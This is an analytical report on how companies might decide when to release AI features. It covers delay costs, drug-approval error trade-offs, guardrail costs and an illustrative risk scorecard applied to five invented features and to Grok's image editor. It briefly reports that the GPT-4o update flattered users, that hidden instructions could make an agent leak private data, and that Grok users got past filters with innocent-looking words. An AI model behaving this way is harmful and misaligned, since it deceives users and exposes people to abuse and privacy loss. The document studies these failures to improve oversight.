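Raising the number of features from 45 to 49 a week makes the average wait five times as long. If each week of delay costs $50,000, the average cost per feature rises from $10,000 to $50,000. Meta's case for automating low-risk approvals is strongest at this volume, because removing nine trivial features from the 49 would cut the wait for the other 40 by 90%. A large enough loss from one feature wrongly judged trivial would cancel the saving.

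### How long AI reviews take

There is very little direct evidence on how much AI governance reviews delay releases. The surveys and code studies above measured ordinary software approval or code review. Microsoft and Meta publish how many launch reviews they conduct, but not how long those reviews take. The one to three months that Canada's guide suggests for a peer review is a recommendation, not a measurement. Windows Recall arrived ten months late, but Microsoft spent much of that time rebuilding it, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole delay to the review.

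When calculating what approval costs, a company should count only the days when approval was the last thing missing. If a review takes 30 days, but engineers need 25 of them to fix unrelated bugs, the review delays the launch by five days. For the email assistant, a five-day delay costs about $36,000, compared with $214,000 for the full 30 days. Starting the review during design can therefore save money without making the review less thorough.

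To learn whether a longer review prevents harm, a company could randomly assign low-risk features to a short or a full review. Differences in delay would show up quickly, but differences in harm would take longer to detect. Each group would need about 2,300 features for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1%. Even if every generative AI feature took part, Microsoft would need nearly two years at its current rate. A company could get an earlier answer by also counting the serious faults that each kind of review finds.

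### What drug approval can teach

Medicine has a more developed method for weighing the two kinds of error. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should be willing to approve a useless drug. Drug trials conventionally limit that chance to 2.5%, whatever the disease. The three researchers instead chose the limit that would minimise total expected harm to patients:

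| Disease | Conventional limit | Limit that minimises expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2% to 1.5% |

Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, so rejecting a drug that works does great harm. Patients with prostate cancer usually have better options, so the side effects of a useless drug matter relatively more.

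An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method:

1. Score the severity of the disease from deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm from a drug's side effects gets 0.07 for every disease.
2. Multiply each score by the number of patients that a wrong decision would affect. Add the harm during the trial, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone waits for a good one.
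3. Assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then find the trial size and passing mark with the lowest expected harm.

For a given trial size, the best passing mark is d/2 − ln(r)/d, where d is the expected benefit of a working drug, measured in standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in the trial's result), and r is the harm from rejecting a working drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one.

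For pancreatic cancer, r is 0.71/0.07, or about 10, and d is about 2.8. The passing mark is 0.6 standard errors, which a useless drug would reach by luck about 27% of the time. For prostate cancer, r is about 0.7 and d is about 4.3. The passing mark rises to 2.25 standard errors, which a useless drug would reach by luck 1.2% of the time.

The results depend heavily on guesses. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60%, the best limit rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. A product manager who is slightly too optimistic about a feature could justify a very lax limit in the same way.

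The method can set the limit in the earlier test of the email assistant, where a sound version makes serious mistakes in 1% of cases and a faulty one in 5%. With 100 test cases and even odds that the version is sound, the best limit depends on which error does more harm:

| Harm from a mistaken release, compared with an unnecessary hold | Mistakes to allow | Chance of holding the sound version | Chance of releasing the faulty version |
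|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 3 | 1.8% | 25.8% |
| The same | 2 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 times as much | 0 | 63.4% | 0.6% |

A tool that suggests subject lines might belong in the first row and an assistant that handles medical records in the last, so a single pass mark for all AI features would be wrong for at least one of them.

The analogy with medicine has limits. A drug trial tests a fixed substance on one disease against a control group, whereas an AI feature may change next month and people may use it for purposes that nobody tested. Patients who take an experimental drug also bear most of its risks, but an email assistant that leaks a conversation harms people who never chose to use it.

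The benefits also differ. A patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept a high chance that a drug is useless, but someone without an AI email assistant can write the emails themselves. Few AI features can justify an approval error rate as high as the one for pancreatic cancer drugs. The FDA also doesn't profit from the drugs it approves, while a company that reviews its own feature usually profits from releasing it. That is a good reason to have someone outside the product team estimate the harms.

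### The running cost of guardrails

Releasing with guardrails avoids most of the delay, but for as long as guardrails stay in place, they wrongly refuse some requests, use extra computing power and take up people's time. Measurements from one product are often hard to apply to another, so a team should measure these effects for its own guardrails.

Suppose the email assistant handles a million requests a week, worth five cents each. A filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of them and adds 10% to a weekly computing bill of $20,000. Users also spend five seconds confirming each of the 200,000 emails they send every week, and their time is worth $30 an hour.

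| Cost | Calculation | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused requests | 5,000 × $0.05 | $250 |
| Extra computing | 10% of $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Confirming emails | 278 hours × $30 | $8,333 |
| **Total** | | **$10,583** |

These guardrails would cost about $550,000 over a year, more than twice the cost of the four-week review. If the review could fix the underlying fault and make the confirmation step unnecessary, the longer wait would be cheaper.

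Wrong refusals are the smallest item in the table but could still be the most serious, because they rarely fall evenly across users. If all 5,000 came from 10,000 requests by security staff, the filter would block half of their requests while the average user noticed nothing. A team should measure refusals separately for each major group of users.

Some wrong refusals are worth accepting, as when Microsoft made MAI-Image-1's filter stricter to protect children. The computing cost is easier to judge because the team can run the same requests with and without the filter and compare the bills.

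User friction is harder to measure because people change their behavior in response to it. The time AI-written code spends in human review at one company is a measured example of the delay approval can add, but reviewers there also approved about half of all pull requests without comment. People who see too many confirmation requests may do the same.

The email assistant could ask for confirmation only when a message goes to a new recipient or contains an attachment. If 20% of emails meet either condition, the weekly cost of confirmation falls from $8,333 to $1,667. The team would then need to measure how many serious mistakes occur in the other 80%, because an email to a familiar address can still contain the wrong person's bank statement.

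## A worked scorecard for five features

The scorecard below turns the lessons of these releases into rules that a small team could apply. It is only an illustration that nobody has validated, and its cut-offs are judgements, so a company should first test it on 20 past launches to see whether it would have stopped the ones that went wrong.

### The full rule

The team starts with eight factual questions:

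1. Can anyone under 18 open the feature?
2. Can it send, publish, buy, delete or change anything?
3. Does it read text or files from strangers?
4. Does it handle health, financial or other private data?
5. Does it remember users between sessions?
6. Can it make or alter pictures, audio or video of real people?
7. Will people ask it for advice about health or personal problems?
8. How many people will be able to use it, and who else could it harm?

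The questions are factual, like Microsoft's. An answer of "don't know" counts as "yes", unlike on Canada's form. Someone outside the team checks the answers against the feature's settings.

The answers decide which blocking criteria apply:

| The feature must wait if | Applies when | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| It produces sexual content with or about a minor, or a sexualised picture of a real person who has not agreed to it | Yes to 1 or 6 | Meta's chatbot guidelines, Grok |
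| Hidden instructions make it disclose private data | Yes to 3 and 4 | The Copilot Cowork preview |
| It encourages self-harm or stopping prescribed treatment | Yes to 7 | The GPT-4o update |
| Nobody has tested it against a criterion that applies, or for a group that can open it | Always | OpenAI's missing sycophancy test |

For each of the first three, testers make 1,000 hostile attempts with the guardrails on, or 10,000 if the feature will reach more than 10 million people. One failure stops the release. Even with no failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

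Next, the team scores the feature without its guardrails:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Annoyance | Small loss of time or money | Serious harm to finances, work or health | Death, sexual abuse or ruin | Canada's total, which can dilute a grave harm |
| Reach | Under 1,000 people | Up to 100,000 | Up to 10 million | Over 10 million | GPT-4o |
| Reversibility | Undone in a click | Fixed within a day | Fixed slowly or in part | Permanent | Windows Recall |
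| User vulnerability | Trained staff | Adults in general | Some people who are ill or in distress | Children, or many people in crisis | Meta's companion chatbots |
| Autonomy | User decides what to do with a draft | User is likely to rely on the answer | Acts after approval | Acts or publishes unaided | Copilot Cowork |
| Ease of misuse | Little to gain | Needs skill or inside access | Needs patience and rewording | One plain request | Claude Mythos Preview |
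| Novelty | Already in use | Familiar feature, new model or users | New to the company | New to everyone | Windows Recall |

Vulnerability covers everyone the feature could harm, including a child in a photograph who has never used it. The total, out of 21, measures inherent risk and sets the tier:

| Tier | Inherent score | Main guardrails | Decision due within | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
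| Low | 0–6, with no 3s | Standard filters and access limits | 2 working days | 12 months |
| Medium | 7–12, or less with a 3 outside severity | Preview, stricter filters, regular checks | 10 working days | 6 months |
| High | 13–21, or any total with a 3 for severity | Small first group, approval of each action, full log | 20 working days | 3 months |

The guardrails are a short version of the tiers suggested by Microsoft's products. After testing the guardrails, the team scores the feature again for residual risk. A score can fall only if a test shows that a guardrail works, or if the guardrail removes an ability or limits access. Novelty falls by one point after each clean stage of live use, but only for the groups that took part. Severity rarely falls, because a filter makes abuse less common but no less harmful.

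The tier doesn't change after the second score. A team therefore can't escape the strongest guardrails by earning one more mitigation point, as a Canadian department can. The decision follows from three rules:

- **Wait** if a blocking criterion fails or the residual score is 13 or more.
- **Release with guardrails** if the residual score is 12 or less and the tier is Medium or High.
- **Release** if the tier is Low.

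Each decision has a named owner outside the product team. Outsiders could not identify the owners of the Recall and Mythos holds. If the owner misses the deadline, a more senior manager makes the decision, and the feature does not launch automatically. The owner of a hold must review it every 30 days and then release the feature, extend the hold with a new reason or cancel the project.

A team can appeal a hold, and a tester can appeal a release. OpenAI's testers who had doubts about a release had no formal way to appeal it. Someone who took no part in the original decision answers each appeal in writing within five working days. An approval expires on its set date, or sooner if the model, tools or audience change. For the same reason, Zeloni and colleagues repeat their checks when a judge changes.

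### Five features

The five features and their test results are invented. Each cell shows the inherent score, then the residual score:

| | Meeting summariser | Refund assistant | Email agent | Health companion | Photo editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Reach | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Reversibility | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
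| User vulnerability | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Autonomy | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Ease of misuse | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| Novelty | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| **Total** | **4 → 4** | **9 → 7** | **15 → 12** | **15 → 14** | **15 → 12** |
| Tier | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Blocking criteria | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed: no tests for teenagers | Failed: 4 of 1,000 attempts |
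| **Decision** | **Release** | **Release with guardrails** | **Release with guardrails** | **Wait** | **Wait** |

The meeting summariser serves 800 employees, and its most likely mistake is a wrong action item that wastes someone's afternoon. Only people invited to a meeting can open its summary. If the company later wants to use the summariser for disciplinary hearings, the feature needs a new score.

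The refund assistant tells 400,000 customers whether they can return what they bought. It quotes the current policy word for word, passes unclear cases to a person and cannot issue refunds itself. The company also honours any refund the assistant wrongly promises and compensates customers the assistant wrongly turns away. That guardrail lowers the reversibility score to 0 and gives the company a good reason to fix mistakes quickly.

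The email agent barely passes, with a total of 12. It starts with a preview for 50,000 accounts, asks the user to approve every message and has no "Don't ask again" button. If the company opens it to a million customers, reach goes back up to 2 and the total rises to 13, which means the wider release must wait. A clean preview would lower novelty to 1 and bring the total back to 12. The wider release therefore needs its own review, and it can't pass without evidence from the preview.

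The health companion answers medical questions, remembers earlier conversations and would be open to teenagers. It fails twice, on its total and on the missing tests. Before teenagers can use it, the team must meet four exit conditions:

- Clinicians who treat adolescents find no encouragement of self-harm or stopping treatment in 1,000 hostile attempts, including long conversations.
- Users can see and delete everything the companion remembers about them.
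- Two pilots with teenagers, the first supervised by clinicians, finish without a blocking failure.
- The residual score is 12 or less.

The two clean pilots would lower novelty from 2 to 0 and the total from 14 to 12. An adults-only version can launch sooner if the team has already finished a clean pilot with adults. That version scores 2 for vulnerability and 1 for novelty, for a total of 12. It can launch to a small group, with vetted sources, follow-up questions and a route to emergency help.

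The photo editor shows why the blocking criteria are separate from the total. Its filters lower the total to 12, which would be low enough, but four of 1,000 hostile attempts still produced a sexualised picture of a real person. To meet its exit conditions, the editor must produce no such pictures in 1,000 new attempts written by outside testers, and must wrongly refuse no more than 1% of ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from a beach photograph. Until then, the company can release a version that edits only pictures without people.

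### Moving one score and one cut-off

Suppose the filters work less well than the teams thought, so ease of misuse rises by one point for every feature. Or suppose the company keeps the scores but changes the total at which a feature must wait:

| Feature | Residual score | Decision | Misuse one point higher | Wait from 12 | Wait from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 4 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
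| Refund assistant | 7 | Guardrails | Guardrails | Guardrails | Guardrails |
| Email agent | 12 | Guardrails | **Wait** | **Wait** | Guardrails |
| Health companion, adults only | 12 | Guardrails | **Wait** | **Wait** | Guardrails |
| Health companion, all ages | 14 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Photo editor | 12 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The same two releases move in both cases. The points total is least reliable for features like these, which could do serious harm but pass every blocking test. Canada's cut-offs have the same weakness, and adding equally weighted scores makes it worse here, because a fatal mistake scores 3 for severity and another 3 for reversibility.

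When a feature scores 12 or 13 in total, a second person should score it without seeing the first result. If the two scorers disagree about whether the feature should wait, the owner decides and records why. The second scoring should take no more than a day or two, because delay has drawbacks too.

### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it through its own app and website, inside the social network X, or by tagging its public account on X, which posts its answers where others can see them. In late December 2025, users began telling that account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) supplies most of these dates:

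| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Grok's public account gains the ability to generate images, then to edit them |
| July 2025 | A new model preserves the faces in edited photographs better |
| 23–24 December | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including other people's, and leads to Grok's website |
| 28 December | The companies become aware of the abuse. Grok's account posts an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls |
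| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 January 2026 | Only paying users can now generate images through the public account, and xAI blocks sexualised edits of real people there |
| 14 January | xAI extends the blocks to the rest of X and to Grok's app and website, by its own account |

The new restrictions had gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that on the morning of 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear. A week later, Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

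Two groups estimated how many sexualised images the public account had posted:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | A random 20,000 |
| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | AI-assisted classification |
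| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so its total is not a count of illegal images, or even of images made without consent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the sample counts behind the Center's estimate. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. But even the lower overall estimate is 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

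X told the Commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. A company that measured this problem by user reports would have missed nearly all of it.

#### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, as Euronews (2026) reported. Other authorities have moved more slowly:

- **Canada.** In June 2026 the Commissioner found that both companies had broken privacy law, and recommended suspending the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) has no power to issue orders.
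- **United Kingdom.** The media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. By October it had moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented.
- **European Union.** The European Commission's investigation was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argued that existing law should have prevented the scandal.
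- **United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

The EU has also written something close to the first blocking criterion into law. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such material. Companies still have to decide what "reasonable" means, and running a fixed number of hostile tests would be a good start.

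#### What the scorecard would have said

Image editing through Grok's public account scores 3 on every factor except novelty, where it scores 1, for a total of 19. The companies said that abusers got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss". Even if every abuser had needed such tricks, the total would be 18, and the feature would still have had to wait.

That score benefits from hindsight. Before the scandal, xAI's own privacy assessment rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The company did not assess the public account separately, because it saw the account as just another way to reach existing features. X's annual risk reports did not assess Grok at all, and one classed child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", as Vergnolle found. An equally optimistic team might have scored the editor like this:

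| Factor | With hindsight | Optimistic team |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 2 |
| Reach | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2 |
| User vulnerability | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of misuse | 3 | 1 |
| Novelty | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **12** |

The editor would have passed with a total of 12. But the blocking criterion doesn't depend on these ratings. The feature clearly altered pictures of real people, so the team would have had to make 10,000 hostile attempts. In the Center's sample, about one image in 200 was a sexualised image of a child. At that rate, even 1,000 attempts would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem.

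The date of the review matters too. The public account posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December, which included the new button's first week, and 14 times as many in the nine days after Musk's post. The button may have made the abuse worse, as the Commissioner believes, but the public account had already been able to edit photographs for about eight months. The best time for the test was before April 2025, and a review of the button alone could have missed the danger.

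The scorecard approval should therefore also expire if weekly use triples, and the owner must then review the feature within a day. The owner also needs the power to switch the feature off. X and xAI took 11 days from the first warning to introduce their main technical restrictions.

Limiting the public account to paying users cut the number of images but did not make each request safer. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the limit merely made the abuse profitable, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", intended to attract users. The company says such images have no place on X or in Grok, and no court has ruled on the claims. If Virginia is right, a better scorecard would not have helped, because the people in charge wanted a product that it would have blocked.

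### A rule for model updates

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 exposes a different weakness. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so a team might have scored only what was new:

| Factor | The change alone | ChatGPT as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 3 |
| Reach | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 3 |
| User vulnerability | 1 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of misuse | 0 | 2 |
| Novelty | 0 | 1 |
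| **Total** | **6** | **16** |

The change alone would be in the Medium tier, and only because of its reach. Medium features need a preview. OpenAI had already run a small trial and users liked the new version, so the flattering model would have passed the scorecard.

Scoring the whole product fixes this but creates another problem, because a total of 16 would hold back every future update, including the good ones. Holding an update also leaves the old version in use, so it doesn't remove the product's existing risks. Updates to a released product therefore need their own rule:

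1. Answer the intake questions and score the whole product, however small the change. The total sets the tier but does not decide the release.
2. Repeat every blocking test, and test each behaviour that the company's own rules forbid or discourage.
3. Have reviewers compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which.
4. If a tester records a doubt, test for that specific problem before launch.
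5. Wait if the update fails a blocking test, exceeds a fixed limit on any other fault, or is worse than the old version by more than a margin set in advance.

The second step would have required a sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked, and the fourth would have given the company a way to measure what seemed "slightly off". The fixed limits catch faults that both versions share.

A team can release an urgent safety fix first and complete the tests within a week. Without this exception, the rule could delay a repair like OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt.

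### A stricter tool for AI agents

The illustrative scorecard lets a feature score 3 on one factor without automatically entering the High tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, allow no such exception. ARC, published in July, helps organisations classify AI agents they build themselves. It scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, including autonomy, memory, reversibility, data sensitivity and the routes by which data can leave:

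| Tier | Published rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent acts with full autonomy | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, perhaps board approval |

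The average has no effect on these tiers. If every dimension scores 1, the average is also 1, and a single 2 makes the agent Medium.

Liu and colleagues applied ARC to seven typical agents and rated four High, three Medium and none Low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer was rated Medium, because it remembers the session and can see internal files. Some of the ratings look too low under ARC's own definitions. An agent that can carry out transactions should score 3 for action authority, but the shopping and payments example scores 1. A public-facing system should score 3 for the scale of possible harm, but the example that includes customer-facing question-and-answer agents also scores 1. Correcting those scores would put both examples in the High tier.

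Of the five features, ARC would probably rate the meeting summariser Medium and the other four High. The refund assistant would need outside validation simply because the public can use it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the method too restrictive, but argue that no number of low scores should offset a serious risk and that early warnings help teams build better guardrails. Their argument is persuasive for an agent that can empty a bank account, but much less so for one that quotes a returns policy. If most agents are rated High, the tier no longer helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.

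ARC does cover some risks that the illustrative scorecard handles poorly. It accounts for whether an agent controls other agents, and it assigns a group of agents the tier of its highest-tier member, a rule worth borrowing. But it has no separate score for vulnerable users or ease of misuse, the two factors that mattered most for Grok. It also recommends controls without scoring the agent again after testing, so even excellent guardrails don't change an agent's tier.
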